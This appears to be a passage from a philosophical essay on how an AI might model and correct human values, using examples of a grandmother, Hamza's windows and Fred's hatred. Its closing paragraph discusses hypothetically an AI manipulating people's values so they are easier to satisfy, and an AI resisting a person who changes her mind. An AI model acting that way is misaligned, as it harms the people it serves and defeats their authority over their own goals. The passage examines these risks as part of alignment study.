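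The alternative is that these divisions merely reflect values found elsewhere. That is true of a robot whose designer first decides what to reward and then picks the most useful way of representing its surroundings:

value of a representation = expected utility of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

A robot that trims the hedges of a maze needs to represent their height, but a robot that only has to find the way out can use a floor plan. The ways people divide up the world have other sources, possibly including language. In a study by Johannes Gerwien and Christiane von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers tended to mark changes of direction and German speakers didn't, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion.

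This shows that present goals don't fully explain how people divide events, but not that French speakers *value* changes of direction. Aronowitz also knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive the way Masha's seem to. A modeller can still accept the weaker claim that changing a person's divisions can change what she chooses.

In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always picks whatever is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double glazing, although he knows that a visible coating makes more difference. Suppose uncoated windows kill six birds a year and coated ones kill one, and that 40% of double-glazed windows and 30% of single-glazed ones are coated. Hamza expects 4 deaths with double glazing and 4.5 with single, so he buys double. Had he asked about coatings, he could have reduced the deaths to 1. On the usual view, he values birds and should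 ask a better question. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly fails to ask, he doesn't wholly care about birds. If so, an AI that rewrote his options would be resolving his ambivalence for him. Conversely, Zaid picks up his brother's habit of sorting things by their effect on birds, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds.

A grandmother may divide her year by the anniversaries of events in her marriage, including the day her husband died. An ordinary calendar predicts her health just as well, so a modeller simplifying the variables would treat those days like any others. An AI planning with the simplified model could then schedule her hip operation for the anniversary of his death, because nothing in the model would indicate that it should ask her first.

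### Four kinds of correction

The family could accept some corrections and refuse others. Fixing arithmetic is the least controversial. The daughter would probably agree that her credences of 0.3 for flu, 0.6 for missing the wedding and 0.4 for both need fixing, though she might not accept a particular repair. The result can depend on whether the modeller repairs the credences before or after updating them on new information. Suppose the family learns that Grandmother does not have the flu. If the modeller has already changed the credences to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.35, the probability that she misses the wedding is now 0.25/0.65, or 0.38. If he updates the original credences instead, he gets 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, which is a valid probability and needs no repair.

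People also accept most new facts readily. Fred would thank anyone who told him about box B, and the daughter might be glad to learn that she can open the window. A fact that removes a variable is different, because it can also remove the concepts the person would use to judge the result.

With concepts, it is harder to tell whether someone recognizes a correction or simply adopts it. If a modeller suggests to Grandmother that "he knows" means "we remember him", she may agree because that is what she meant, or because it is comforting. The order also matters, because she loses little if she adopts this meaning before she stops believing in spirits, but otherwise she may already have given the table away by the time she adopts it.

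Revising norms is the most disputable correction. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but says he wants to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of what Fred wants. Most people would agree, but making Fred consistent doesn't require this result, because strengthening his hatred until he gave up his principle would also make him consistent. Yudkowsky can appeal to Fred's wish to become someone who hates no one, but he would then be using one of Fred's norms to correct another of his attitudes.

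Asking whether the person recognizes the result is therefore a useful test, but an AI could learn to pass it by changing the person. Demski warns that an AI told to satisfy human values, while still unsure what they are, has an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. One remedy is to have the AI serve only the values Grandmother has at each moment, so that it gains nothing by changing them later. Its goals will then shift whenever hers do. Another is to have it serve the values she had just before it started running. That gives it stable goals, but it might resist her if she changed her mind about the table.
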